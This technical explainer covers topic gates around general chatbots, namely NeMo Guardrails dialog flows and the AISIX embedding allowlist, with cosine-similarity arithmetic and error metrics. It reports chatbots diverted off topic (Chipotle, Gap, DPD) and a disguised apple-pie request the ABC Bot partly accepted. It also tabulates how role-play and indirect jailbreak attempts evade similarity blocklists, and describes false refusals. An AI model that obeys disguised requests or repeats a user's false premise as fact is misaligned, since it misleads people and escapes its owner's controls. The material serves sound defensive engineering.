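# Topic gates around general language models: dialog rails, similarity checks and how they fail

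## What a topic gate is and how its errors are measured

Suppose an online shop wants a support assistant that tracks orders and handles returns. The quickest way to get one is to rent access to a general model, meaning a language model that can answer on almost any subject, and put the shop's name on it. The same model can also write software, discuss a rash or compose a poem, which the shop doesn't want it to do. A *topic gate* is a component, separate from the general model's own instructions and training, that decides whether a request or a reply is on a permitted topic. The product's *scope* is the set of requests its owner wants it to serve, and any other request is out of scope. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) formally defines the task as deciding whether a request x falls inside a scope S, and rejecting or rerouting x if it does not.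 Researchers often treat this as a case of "out-of-distribution detection", the wider problem of detecting inputs unlike those a system normally handles.

Earlier customer-service bots had little need for a topic gate. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the bots' designers defined a fixed set of user intents in advance and wrote a fixed set of replies. These bots were rigid and laborious to build, but they could not discuss medicine because nobody had written replies about it.

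### Why a shop narrows its assistant

Wasted computing is one reason. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a nearly identical shop as their example and point out that answering a medical question there uses compute on traffic the service does not support and risks an unreliable answer. In March 2026 developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write Python code, and CX Foundation (2026) reported that users were diverting Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus in much the same way. The sums may be small, though. In Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, the law professor Yafit Lev-Aritz said the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs, and the attorney Joseph DeMarco compared it to taking too many free cheese samples at Costco.

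Embarrassment probably worries owners more. The Information reported that in December 2025 the startup Sierra apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after a user got the Gap.com chatbot, which runs on Sierra's software, to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Two years earlier, the delivery firm DPD switched off its chatbot after a customer who couldn't get help with a missing parcel asked it for a poem criticising the company and it wrote one.

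A topic gate can also reduce a company's liability, but less than one might expect. The University of Sydney (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Air Canada's chatbot described a policy that did not exist, a customer relied on it, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. The customer was asking about the airline's own fares, so a perfect topic gate would have let his question through. Much the same is true of the shop in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, whose chatbot offered a customer 80% off an order of more than £8,000. A gate can, however, reduce the number of subjects on which the company is responsible for the chatbot's answers. This matters most in regulated work. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about configuration and documentation for a clinical research platform.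 If it gives treatment advice to a user who asks for it, the company may have breached a regulatory boundary even when the advice is correct.

### Where the gate sits

The obvious place for a topic gate is in front of the general model. The gate checks the customer's message first, and if it is out of scope, the general model never runs, which saves the computation needed for a reply. However, the gate has to judge the message without the rest of the conversation, which can change what the message means. For example, "And for children?" is harmless after a question about shoe sizes but is a medical query after a question about painkillers.

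A gate can instead work between the turns of a dialogue. It tracks where the conversation stands and determines which step may come next, so it can interpret a follow-up such as "And for children?" in context. But someone has to describe the permitted steps, and customers do not reliably follow them.

The last place to put a gate is on the reply, where it checks what the general model wrote. It can catch an answer that went off topic even though the question looked harmless. By then the shop has already paid for the text, and the customer has waited for it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists all of these positions, along with checks on retrieved documents and on calls to outside tools, and describes input and output checks as the most common. A company can use several at once.

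None of this is the same as telling the model to stay on topic. Most products do that too, through a *system prompt*: text that the owner places ahead of every conversation, such as "You help customers with orders and returns; decline anything else." The general model reads this text together with the customer's message and writes one reply. Judging the request and answering it happen in the same pass, and if the model goes along with an out-of-scope request, nothing else stands in the way. A gate produces a verdict of its own, and ordinary software acts on it. (The gate may well contain a language model. It still counts as a gate if that model's job is to give the verdict and the surrounding program enforces it.)

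OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to rely on system prompts for strict control of behaviour, because users can write messages that override them. It recommends putting an independent check outside the model. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) found that models with only a system prompt to define their purpose missed 12.24% of plainly out-of-scope questions on average, though newer models may do better. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) define "off-topic" as irrelevant to the domain that the system prompt sets out, so their gate uses the prompt to determine what is in scope. They also note that a company can update an external gate without retraining the general model.

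Gates also differ in how they handle requests nobody foresaw. An *allowlist* admits only requests that match a permitted topic, while a *blocklist* admits any request that doesn't match a forbidden one. Suppose the shop could use either an allowlist covering orders and returns or a blocklist covering medicine, law and politics. If a customer asks for help with a wedding speech, the request matches neither list, so the allowlist refuses it and the blocklist admits it. Another customer might ask whether a parcel left with a neighbour counts as delivered. If that question also matches neither list, the allowlist turns away a legitimate customer and the blocklist correctly admits the question.

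### From a text to a score to a decision

Many gates use embeddings to define "matches" in a way a computer can apply. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. It comes from a model trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Say the shop stores one example of a permitted request, "Where is my parcel?", with the invented embedding (3, 4). A customer types "My package hasn't come", which gets (4, 3). Drawn as arrows from the origin of a graph, the two point in nearly the same direction. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. To compute it, multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, add the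 results, and divide by the product of the two arrows' lengths. Both arrows here have length 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5, and so

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96.

Only direction counts. An embedding of (8, 6), twice as long, would also score 0.96.

Three more messages come in:

- "Write a Python function that sorts a list" sits at (4, −3) and scores 0.
- "Write a Python script that tracks my parcel" sits at (5, 0) and scores 15/25, or 0.60. It is a request for code, but it has a parcel in it.
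- "The zip broke after two days" is an ordinary returns query. It sits at (−3, 4) and scores 7/25, or 0.28, because it has little to do with the whereabouts of a parcel.

The gate turns scores into decisions using a *threshold*, the score at which its decision changes. With the threshold at 0.5, this allowlist admits the late package and the tracking script and refuses the sorting function and the broken zip. Two of those decisions are wrong. Refusing the zip is a *false refusal*, where the gate turns away an in-scope request. Admitting the script is a *false admission*, where the gate lets through an out-of-scope request. With the threshold at 0.7 the gate refuses both the script and the zip, and at 0.25 it admits both. No threshold gets all four requests right, because the script scores higher than the zip. Fixing this requires better scores, which a second stored example about faulty goods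 could provide.

Where to put the threshold depends on which error does more harm, and false refusals are easy to underrate because they seldom attract public attention. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reported an exception in which the bank's chatbot reprimanded a customer for typing the word "virgin". More often, the customer gives up on the bot. According to Vartabedian (2026), in *Why customers are fed up with AI chatbots*, few things make people demand a human agent as quickly as a bot that misunderstands them. The business then pays for both the bot and the agent.

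### Counting the errors

Measuring a gate takes a set of test requests that people have already labelled as in scope or out of scope. The word *positive* means "flagged as out of scope" in all the figures that follow, so a false positive is a false refusal and a false negative is a false admission. Here are made-up counts for 1,000 requests to the shop:

| | Gate flags it | Gate admits it | Total |
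|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| In scope | 45 | 855 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of out-of-scope requests that the gate flags (90 of 100, or 0.90). *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are out of scope (90 of 135, or 0.67). The *false-positive rate* is the share of in-scope requests that the gate flags (45 of 900, or 5%).

The gate has a false-positive rate of only 5%, but its precision is 0.67, which means that a third of its refusals go to legitimate customers. In-scope requests outnumber the others nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. The same gate would have a precision of 0.95 on a test set split half and half, and 0.27 in a shop where only one request in fifty is out of scope. Published precision figures may therefore not carry over to a shop, because researchers often test on balanced sets (Chua and colleagues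 generated theirs that way), while a shop's customers mostly ask about their orders.

Precision and recall also belong to one particular threshold. To compare gates without choosing one, researchers report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold slides from one extreme to the other. It has a simpler reading: the chance that a random out-of-scope request scores as more out of scope than a random in-scope one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The four messages above show how it works. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives a score that rises as a request looks further out of scope:

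- in scope: 0.04 for the late package and 0.72 for the broken zip;
- out of scope: 1.00 for the sorting function and 0.40 for the tracking script.

That makes four possible pairs of one out-of-scope and one in-scope message. The out-of-scope message has the higher score in three of them, but in the fourth, the script scores lower than the zip, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A gate with a good AUROC can still make poor decisions at a particular threshold. When Chua and colleagues tested plain cosine similarity between system prompts and user prompts, the AUROC was 0.89, but the method caught only 42% of off-topic prompts at the threshold they used. The last measure, the *false-positive rate at 95% recall* (FPR@95), therefore uses a threshold at which the gate flags 95% of out-of-scope requests, and gives the share of in-scope requests it also flags. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, a standard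 detector with an AUROC of 0.89 had an FPR@95 of 50%, so a shop using it to catch 95% of stray requests would have turned away half of its legitimate ones.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed work on image recognition and found that papers disagree on which class is the positive one. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC, but it changes what FPR@95 measures. In *In or Out?* (2023), for example, the positives are the in-distribution inputs, so FPR@95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution ones. An FPR@95 of 5% under that definition is a rate of false admissions, and a reader who takes it for a rate of false refusals will misjudge the gate.

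Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also point out that even a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the in-scope test requests from the rest without error. If the two groups' scores nearly touch, a slightly different threshold or slightly different traffic brings the errors back. Benchmarks hide this problem when they set a new threshold for each test set. A shop cannot do that, because it has one threshold and does not know what people will ask tomorrow. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose fixing the threshold beforehand, using in-scope data or a separate validation set, and keeping it unchanged across every test.

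## NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails: matching messages to written dialog flows

In NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, developers write the permitted steps of a dialogue in a small rule language called Colang. Every message between the customer and the general model passes through the toolkit. NVIDIA calls any rule that controls what the bot does a *rail*, and a *topical rail* is one that keeps a conversation on chosen subjects.

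### A flow in Colang

The online shop might start with this:

```
define user ask about delivery
  "Where is my parcel?"
  "My package hasn't come"
  "When will my order arrive?"

define flow
  user ask about delivery
  bot answer delivery question
```

The first block names a kind of message and gives three examples of it. The name, "ask about delivery", is a *canonical form*, a short plain-English phrase for what the user wants. The second block is a *flow*, which sets the bot's next step. When a customer asks about delivery, the bot answers the question. The shop can write a fixed reply for that step or let the general model generate one. A longer flow can also branch, or run the shop's own code to look up an order before the bot replies.

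Canonical forms resemble the fixed intents of older customer-service bots, but Rebedea and colleagues point out that a language model writes them and the developer's list only guides it. If a customer asks for a wedding speech, the model can write "ask for a speech" even though nobody at the shop defined that phrase.

### From message to reply

Suppose a customer types "Has my jumper shipped yet?" NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages between that message and the reply.

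The toolkit computes an embedding of the message and compares it with the embeddings of all the example messages in the configuration. It puts the five nearest examples in a prompt together with their canonical forms. The prompt also contains the owner's general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation. From this prompt, a language model, usually the general model itself, writes a canonical form for the new message, ideally "ask about delivery".

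The embeddings only determine which examples the language model sees. According to NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*, the default search uses a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and sets no minimum score, so the nearest examples go into the prompt however distant they are. A request for a wedding speech may appear alongside five examples about parcels and refunds, and the language model has to recognize that none of them fits. The prompt also includes the conversation, so the language model can work out that "And for children?" refers to painkillers if the earlier messages were about them.

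In the second stage, the toolkit looks for a flow that covers this canonical form. If it finds one, the flow determines the next step without any influence from the language model. The step can be a message or an action, such as looking up an order. After each step, the toolkit looks for the next one until none are left.

In the third stage, the toolkit retrieves example replies that suit the chosen step, along with passages from the company's documents if the developer has supplied any, and the general model uses them to write the reply. Rebedea and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero for the first two stages and to 0.7 or 1 for the reply. This lets the wording vary while the route through the flows stays much the same.

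Each stage can need its own call to a language model, and the calls have to run one after another. In 2023 Rebedea and colleagues put the cost and delay at about three times those of an ordinary reply. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes a single-call mode, added since then, in which the model names the intent, chooses the step and writes the reply together. This is quicker and uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process and vendors charge for). But the model then judges the request and answers it in the same pass, as it does with a system prompt.

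### When no flow matches

The customer's request for a wedding speech gets the canonical form "ask for a speech", and the shop has no flow for it. The toolkit retrieves the five most relevant flows, puts them in a prompt, and has the language model predict the next step rather than refusing. NVIDIA implements this as a built-in flow that applies to any user message at priority 0.9. Flows that developers write have priority 1 by default, so they take precedence wherever they apply, and the model chooses the next step only when none does.

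Rebedea and colleagues present this as a strength, and for many products it is one. In their example, a developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets, and when a customer asks to book a flight, the model should generate similar steps without a flow written for flights. But nothing in the flows marks flights as in scope and wedding speeches as out of scope. The model may predict that the bot should decline to write a speech, especially if the general instructions restrict it to orders and returns, or it may predict that the bot should write one. Either way, the result depends on the general model's instructions and judgement, as it did before the shop installed the toolkit.

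Flows for permitted topics therefore don't create an allowlist. A developer can build one by overriding the built-in flow, which NVIDIA allows for advanced uses, and replacing the model's prediction with a refusal. But the delivery flow needs the phrase "ask about delivery". If the model writes "ask about shipping" instead, the strict version refuses a legitimate customer, whereas the default version would probably have given a sensible answer.

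Colang 2.0, a newer version of the language, makes the fallback optional. NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* explains that a simple Colang 2.0 bot responds only to the exact wordings in its flows until the developer activates a flow named "llm continuation", which lets the language model handle anything unexpected. In one example from NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, a bot whose only written flow handles greetings also explains how lemons differ from limes. In another, a bot with a flow for refusing political questions and insults also tells a joke on request.

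A developer can also intercept such messages. The example bot in NVIDIA's *Interaction Loop* has a branch for any intent that its script does not otherwise handle. The model responds there to whatever the user said, but a shop could put a refusal in that branch instead, which would make the script an allowlist. The allowlist would still be only as reliable as the language model's labelling of each message.

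### Refusing whatever matches nothing

In Colang 1.0, a developer can build a strict allowlist with settings and a few ordinary flows. In *embeddings-only* mode, the toolkit skips the model call that writes the canonical form. It instead compares the message with the stored examples and, if the best similarity score exceeds a threshold, gives the message the canonical form of the nearest example.

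Another setting, the *fallback intent*, determines how the toolkit handles messages below the threshold. If the developer leaves it empty, the toolkit uses the language model to generate a canonical form, and the model may again choose the next step. If the developer fills in a phrase, every message below the threshold gets that phrase as its canonical form, and a flow can refuse those messages.

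NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* gives the defaults: the mode is off, and the threshold and the fallback intent are both empty. The shop could put this in its settings file:

```yaml
models:
  - type: main
    engine: openai
    model: name-of-the-general-model

rails:
  dialog:
    user_messages:
      embeddings_only: True
      embeddings_only_similarity_threshold: 0.75
      embeddings_only_fallback_intent: "ask off topic"
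```

and this in its Colang file:

```
define user ask about delivery
  "Where is my parcel?"
  "My package hasn't come"
  "When will my order arrive?"

define user ask about returns
  "How do I send this back?"
  "The zip broke after two days"
  "Can I have a refund?"

define bot refuse off topic
  "Sorry, I can only help with orders and returns."

define flow
  user ask about delivery
  bot answer delivery question

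define flow
  user ask about returns
  bot answer returns question

define flow
  user ask off topic
  bot refuse off topic
```

No example belongs to "ask off topic", so a message is assigned to it only if it scores below 0.75 against all six examples. Every message now leads to one of the three flows, and the language model never picks the next step. For the wedding speech, the toolkit computes an embedding, finds no close match, assigns "ask off topic" and sends the fixed refusal without calling a language model. A delivery question needs one language model call, to write the answer.

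The 0.75 threshold comes from an example by NVIDIA, which recommends raising it to 0.8 if false positives appear and warns that the right value depends on the embedding model. A false positive here is a message that the toolkit wrongly matched to an intent. When the intents are permitted topics, this means an off-topic message was let through, whereas in the error counts above a false positive was a wrongly refused message. If a developer switches the mode on without setting a threshold, the toolkit presumably picks the nearest match however distant it is, and so never refuses a message. The next case, the AISIX gateway, shows how a company might calibrate the threshold.

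NVIDIA also advises using the mode only with sufficient examples. Extra examples help honest customers, but each one also widens the gate. Take the invented embeddings from the earlier arithmetic, and treat the toolkit's score as a cosine similarity. "Write a Python script that tracks my parcel", at (5, 0), scores 0.60 against "Where is my parcel?", at (3, 4), so with that example alone the gate would refuse it. But the shop's file also lists "My package hasn't come", at (4, 3), and against that example the script scores

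(5 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 20 / 25 = 0.80.

The toolkit therefore labels the request "ask about delivery", and the flow's next step is "answer delivery question". The general model receives this step along with the customer's full message, including the request for a Python script. It may talk about the parcel or write the script, since the flow selects only the type of reply and nothing in this configuration checks the reply itself.

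The mode also loses the main advantage of working between turns, because the toolkit matches each message on its own wording. A follow-up such as "And for children?" or "the blue one, please" may score low against every example and draw a refusal in the middle of an on-topic conversation. "Hello" and "thanks" probably will too, unless the shop adds flows for them.

### The apple pie in the employee handbook

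NVIDIA's tutorial *Topical Rails* shows a topical rail handling a disguised request, which is an out-of-scope request worded to look in scope. The tutorial uses the ABC Bot, which answers employees' questions about a fictional company's employee handbook and policies, according to NVIDIA's *Demo Use Case*. At first the bot has general instructions but no dialog flows about forbidden topics. When the user asks how to cook an apple pie, the bot declines because the question is unrelated to company policies.

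The user then rewords the request, saying that company policy lets staff use the kitchen and includes two apple pie recipes, and asks for the first one. Instead of refusing again, the bot agrees, apparently on the user's word, that the handbook contains two recipes and offers to list both. It has not yet produced a recipe, and NVIDIA comments only that it is "starting to cooperate".

To fix this, the tutorial adds a canonical form, "ask about cooking", with two example questions, both about pasta. A flow sends that canonical form to a refusal. The user repeats the message about the handbook, and the toolkit handles it as follows:

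1. A general check on the input lets the message through.
2. The language model labels it "ask about cooking", despite the talk of company policy and the absence of pies from the examples.
3. The flow fixes the next step as a refusal.
4. The model writes the refusal.
5. A check on the output approves it.

The labelling step stopped the request. In this one run, the same model that went along with the request when writing an answer identified the subject correctly when it only had to name the intent. The embeddings-only mode might not have stopped the request, because the message mentions company policy and the use of the kitchen, and its embedding could lie close to that of a permitted question about either.

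In its refusal, the bot told the employee that the company allows cooking in the kitchen, then recommended asking a colleague or consulting a cookbook. The flow required a refusal but left the wording to the model, which repeated part of the user's story as fact. A fixed text, like the one in the shop's configuration, would have avoided this.

NVIDIA defines topical rails as rules that "keep the bot talking only about the topics related to its purpose". Yet the file in the tutorial is a blocklist of seven topics: cooking, hate speech, child abuse, drug manufacturing, violence, self-harm and criminal activity. It stopped the recipe because cooking was on the list. The tutorial's opening says the ABC Bot should avoid investment advice, but the file has no entry for it. If an employee claimed that the handbook recommended two funds and asked for the first, the message would match none of the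 seven flows. The language model would then choose the next step, constrained only by the general instructions and the general checks.

Legitimate questions get answered by the same route. When the user asks how many free days employees have, the model labels the message "ask question about benefits". None of the flows in the tutorial's file covers benefits, and in NVIDIA's words "the bot decided to respond". Letting the bot choose whether to respond worked well for the question about holidays, but it doesn't guarantee that the bot will handle the one on funds properly.

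One disguised message is little evidence of how often such requests succeed. *OffTopicEval*, which a later section covers, measures that for models with system prompts. The tutorial reports that refusing the message took 4 calls to a language model, 3.04 seconds and 1,455 tokens. Labelling the intent took 1.05 seconds and 546 tokens, and writing the refusal took 1.00 seconds and 543 tokens. The checks on the input and output used the rest. Choosing the next step needed no call because the flow supplied it.

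Refusing a message therefore saves no time or money with this gate. The user waits three seconds for the refusal, and the company pays for four calls. A fixed refusal text would remove one call, and the embeddings-only mode would also remove the labelling call.

### What NVIDIA tested in 2023

The evaluation of topical rails by Rebedea and colleagues dates from the toolkit's first year. They took a dataset of customer questions to a bank, gave each of its 77 intents a canonical form and a simple flow, and ran 231 test messages through the result, three for each intent. They counted how often the toolkit arrived at the right canonical form and the right next step, and varied the number of example messages it could search. With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, the results were:

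| Examples per intent | Right canonical form | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| All available | 77% | 83% |
| Three | 65% | 73% |
| One | 50% | 63% |

Rebedea and colleagues concluded that a developer needs at least three examples per intent. Supplying all the available examples, rather than three, added another 12 percentage points for the canonical form. Scores were higher in a second test, on small talk, but followed the same pattern: 89% with all examples, 82% with three and 65% with one.

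The next step was right more often than the canonical form because a slightly wrong phrase could still lead to the right step. A strict allowlist gives up some of this benefit of letting the model fill gaps, and the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, another OpenAI model, suggest how much. It produced the exact canonical form for only 38% of the banking messages, because it tended to word intents differently from the developer. When Rebedea and colleagues also accepted phrases that were similar in meaning, with a threshold of 0.6, the figure rose to 73%. So for about a third of the messages, the model produced a phrase close to the right meaning but not in the developer's words. A gate that refused every unlisted phrase would have turned those customers away. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, got 76% on exact matching, so the problem varied a lot between models. All of these models are now obsolete,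 and current ones may well follow the developer's phrasing better.

The larger problem for evaluating a topic gate is that each of the 231 test messages belonged to one of the 77 banking intents. The test included no off-topic requests, such as a request for a recipe, whether plain or disguised as a question about a credit card. It therefore gives no rate of false admissions, and a system that assigned every off-topic request to some banking intent would have scored just as well. The test doesn't directly give a rate of false refusals either, because it counts confusing two banking intents as an error even though the customer would still have got through the gate.

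In the same paper, Rebedea and colleagues also tested the toolkit's moderation checks on 200 prompts, half of them harmful and half helpful. With gpt-3.5-turbo, checking both input and output blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. But these checks look only for harm, so a good score on this test requires letting through harmless off-topic messages, such as a polite request for a pie recipe.

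Rebedea and colleagues wrote, mainly with safety rules in mind, that whenever possible the toolkit "should not be used as a stand-alone solution" and that developers should combine it with the safeguards that training builds into a model. For assistants that carry out a defined task, they considered the toolkit viable without extra mechanisms, although they also planned to release specially trained models for steps such as writing canonical forms. The banking test offers some support for that view, but only where customers stay on the subject. NVIDIA does not appear to have replaced this test, since *Evaluate Guardrails*, part of its 2026 documentation, still presents the banking and small-talk tests as the initial evaluation of dialog rails.

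### Dialog flows in the current toolkit

NVIDIA still maintains the toolkit (version 0.24.1, according to its *Release Notes*), but dialog flows no longer seem to be its main way to handle off-topic requests. The apple-pie tutorial is now among the guides to Colang 1.0. On its main tutorials page, NVIDIA recommends that developers restrict topics with TopicControl, a model it trained for this purpose, which a later section examines.

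NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines. The older one, LLMRails, runs every type of rail, including custom dialog flows in both versions of Colang. The other, IORails, is built for speed and checks inputs, outputs and tool calls. Since version 0.24.0, IORails can run input and output checks without generating a reply. A company that already has a chatbot could use this to add a gate without rewriting its conversations as flows.

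Flows may also be awkward to combine with recent models. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for an earlier version ruled out using dialog rails with advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers who want to use flows with such a model should check whether that restriction still applies.

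## An embedding-similarity allowlist: the AISIX gateway

A company can compare messages with stored examples, as NeMo's embeddings-only mode does, without using a dialogue toolkit or writing any flows. AISIX, an open-source gateway from API7, does this in front of whichever general model the company uses. A gateway is a server that passes requests and replies between a company's applications and its models, so one check there can cover several products. API7 also sells AISIX Cloud, which adds a dashboard and central management. Version 1.0.0 of AISIX came out on 4 September 2026, according to API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026).

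### The nearest-example rule

Write E(q) for the embedding of a message q, and e₁, …, eₙ for the permitted examples. The message's score is its highest cosine similarity to any example:

s(q) = max { cos(E(q), E(e₁)), …, cos(E(q), E(eₙ)) }

With a threshold τ, the allowlist refuses q if s(q) < τ and admits it otherwise. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* also describes a blocklist version, which refuses a message if its score against any forbidden example reaches a separate threshold. If a company uses both lists, AISIX checks the blocklist first, and the allowlist cannot override a match.

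Because the score is a maximum, a new example can never lower it, so adding examples widens this gate, as it does in NeMo's embeddings-only mode. A message needs only one close example to get in. If a shop stores fifty examples about delivery and one about gift cards, a message close to the gift-card example gets in as easily as one close to a delivery example.

AISIX keeps the examples' embeddings in memory, so each check normally takes only one request to the embedding model. If the embedding service is down, AISIX blocks every message by default, though the company can choose to let unchecked messages through.

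### Three examples and a threshold of 0.3

API7's sample allowlist for a support assistant has three entries: a question about getting a refund, a complaint that a package is late and a question about changing the delivery address. It uses OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small and a threshold of 0.3. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* gives these scores:

| Message | Score | Decision at 0.3 |
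|---|---|---|
| Delivery question | 0.574 | admit |
| Cancellation request | 0.452 | admit |
| Return request | 0.427 | admit |
| Order-status question | 0.309 | admit |
| Highest-scoring off-topic request | 0.180 | refuse |

The gateway classifies every message correctly, but the order-status question passes the threshold by only 0.009. Customers often ask about their orders, and a slightly different wording could easily lower the score by more than that. API7 acknowledges that the margin is small. A threshold of 0.25 would separate the same messages more comfortably, since it is 0.059 below the order-status question and 0.070 above the highest-scoring off-topic request. But a handful of test messages isn't enough to predict how other wordings will score. A request for a Python script that tracks a parcel, for example, would presumably score well above the current off-topic maximum of 0.180,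 because it shares a subject with one of the examples.

The scores are also lower than a newcomer might expect. A delivery question scored only 0.574, though it is plainly in scope for this list. Before version 1.0.0, AISIX had a default threshold of 0.75, which would have refused all four customers. WSO2's gate, described in *Semantic Prompt Guard*, has a default of 0.65, which would also refuse all four if the company used the same embedding model. AISIX no longer has a default and rejects any list without a threshold.

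Short pleasantries can also cause AISIX to refuse legitimate requests. AISIX scores each user message separately, because a short violation could otherwise go undetected in a long, ordinary conversation. If any one message falls below the threshold for every example, AISIX refuses the whole request. A bare "ok, thanks" resembles none of the three examples, so it can fall below the threshold. Chat applications usually resend the earlier conversation with each new message, and by default AISIX screens up to eight user messages, starting with the newest. If the refused "ok, thanks" stays in that history, AISIX also refuses the customer's next question, even if it is about a parcel.

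API7 advises setting the threshold below the score of the lowest-scoring message the company wants to serve. Sometimes a threshold that low also admits unwanted messages, as it did with the broken zip and the tracking script. If "ok, thanks" scored 0.12 (an invented figure), a threshold low enough to admit it would also admit the off-topic request at 0.180. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit formally for caches that reuse old answers.

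The shop could instead add "ok, thanks" to its permitted examples, but this would also admit any other message close to it in embedding space. It could also screen fewer messages per request. That would keep an old "ok, thanks" from blocking later questions, but the customer would still get a refusal when they send it.

### Setting the threshold

API7 recommends setting the threshold in three steps:

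1. **Score samples.** With the gate switched off, the shop enters messages it wants to serve and messages it wants to refuse into a test panel in AISIX Cloud. The panel shows each message's score, the nearest example and the decision the gate would make. The shop should test one message at a time, since the panel treats a pasted conversation as a single text, which may score differently.
2. **Observe real traffic.** In monitor mode, the gate scores customers' messages and logs what it would have refused, but lets everything through. The open-source version has no test panel, so its users start here with a placeholder threshold.
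3. **Enforce.** Once the scores support a threshold, the shop switches the gate to blocking.

The log includes scores for requests the gate would have admitted as well as those it would have refused. If it showed only refusals, a gate that had nothing to refuse would look the same as one that never ran. For an allowlist, the log keeps the lowest score among the messages the gate checked in each request. It does not include the messages themselves, so the shop needs its own transcripts to find out whether a request that scored 0.27 came from a customer or from someone trying to get free Python code.

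Monitoring can miss disguised requests because the gate lets everything through, and a user who wants a poem has no reason to disguise the request until refusals begin. The shop should therefore keep checking the scores after the third step.

False refusals can also show up late, when testers try a release. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about railway specifications, with a guardrail against off-topic questions and other misuse. Five testers asked the first release 108 questions and reported that the refusal message sometimes appeared unnecessarily. In response, the team changed the embedding model, the document search and the system prompt.

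### API7's test of five embedding models

On 1 September 2026 API7 tested five embedding models from four vendors on the same 250 messages, half in English and half in Chinese. The test used blocklists rather than allowlists and covered five forbidden subjects: weapons, illegal drugs, jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its rules), disclosure of personal data, and mentions of competitors. Each subject had its own list of four examples in each language.

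In each language, 75 messages were attempts that the gate should catch, and 40 were ordinary messages that it should let through. Of the ordinary messages, 25 were on a subject related to a forbidden one and 15 were not. The other ten were controls, stored examples that API7 scored against themselves to confirm that an exact copy reaches about 1.

The English results were:

| Embedding model | Highest unrelated message | Highest related message | Median attempt | Attempts scoring no higher than the top related message |
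|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 44% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 56% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 49% |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 57% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 12% |

The highest score of an unrelated message ranged from 0.198 to 0.542 across models, so the same threshold can give very different results. At 0.55, a blocklist using text-embedding-3-large would refuse none of the ordinary messages, while one using gemini-embedding-001 would refuse 55% of them. On an allowlist, a threshold set too low for the model admits unrelated messages. If a shop used the 0.3 threshold from API7's support list with gemini-embedding-001, it might well admit requests for wedding speeches.

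Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026) independently found the same problem in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the default embedding model in NeMo Guardrails, random pairs of queries had an average similarity of about 0. With another model, gte-base, the average was between 0.69 and 0.76. When they used the first model's threshold of 0.55 with gte-base, every query counted as a match, so an allowlist with that model and threshold would have admitted practically anything.

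The geometry of the embeddings probably explains much of this. Some models crowd their embeddings into a narrow part of the space, where even unrelated texts point in similar directions. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 embedding models and found that cosine similarity works well when embeddings are widely spread and poorly when their variation is concentrated in a few directions.

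A different threshold for each model does not remove the overlap in the table's last column. For four of the five models, between 44% and 57% of the attempts scored no higher than the top-scoring ordinary message on a related subject. A threshold high enough to let that message through would therefore miss roughly half the attempts. This measure depends on a single message out of 25, and one odd example could inflate it. API7's other comparison is less fragile. For each model, it took the lowest threshold that refused at most 5% of the ordinary messages, meaning no more than two of the 40, and counted how many attempts the gate caught:

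| Embedding model | Threshold | Near paraphrase | Same intent, rewritten | Role-play | Indirect approach | Same goal, unrelated words | All 75 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.47 | 100% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.43 | 100% | 67% | 40% | 67% | 40% | 63% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.67 | 100% | 93% | 87% | 93% | 73% | 89% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.63 | 100% | 73% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 59% |
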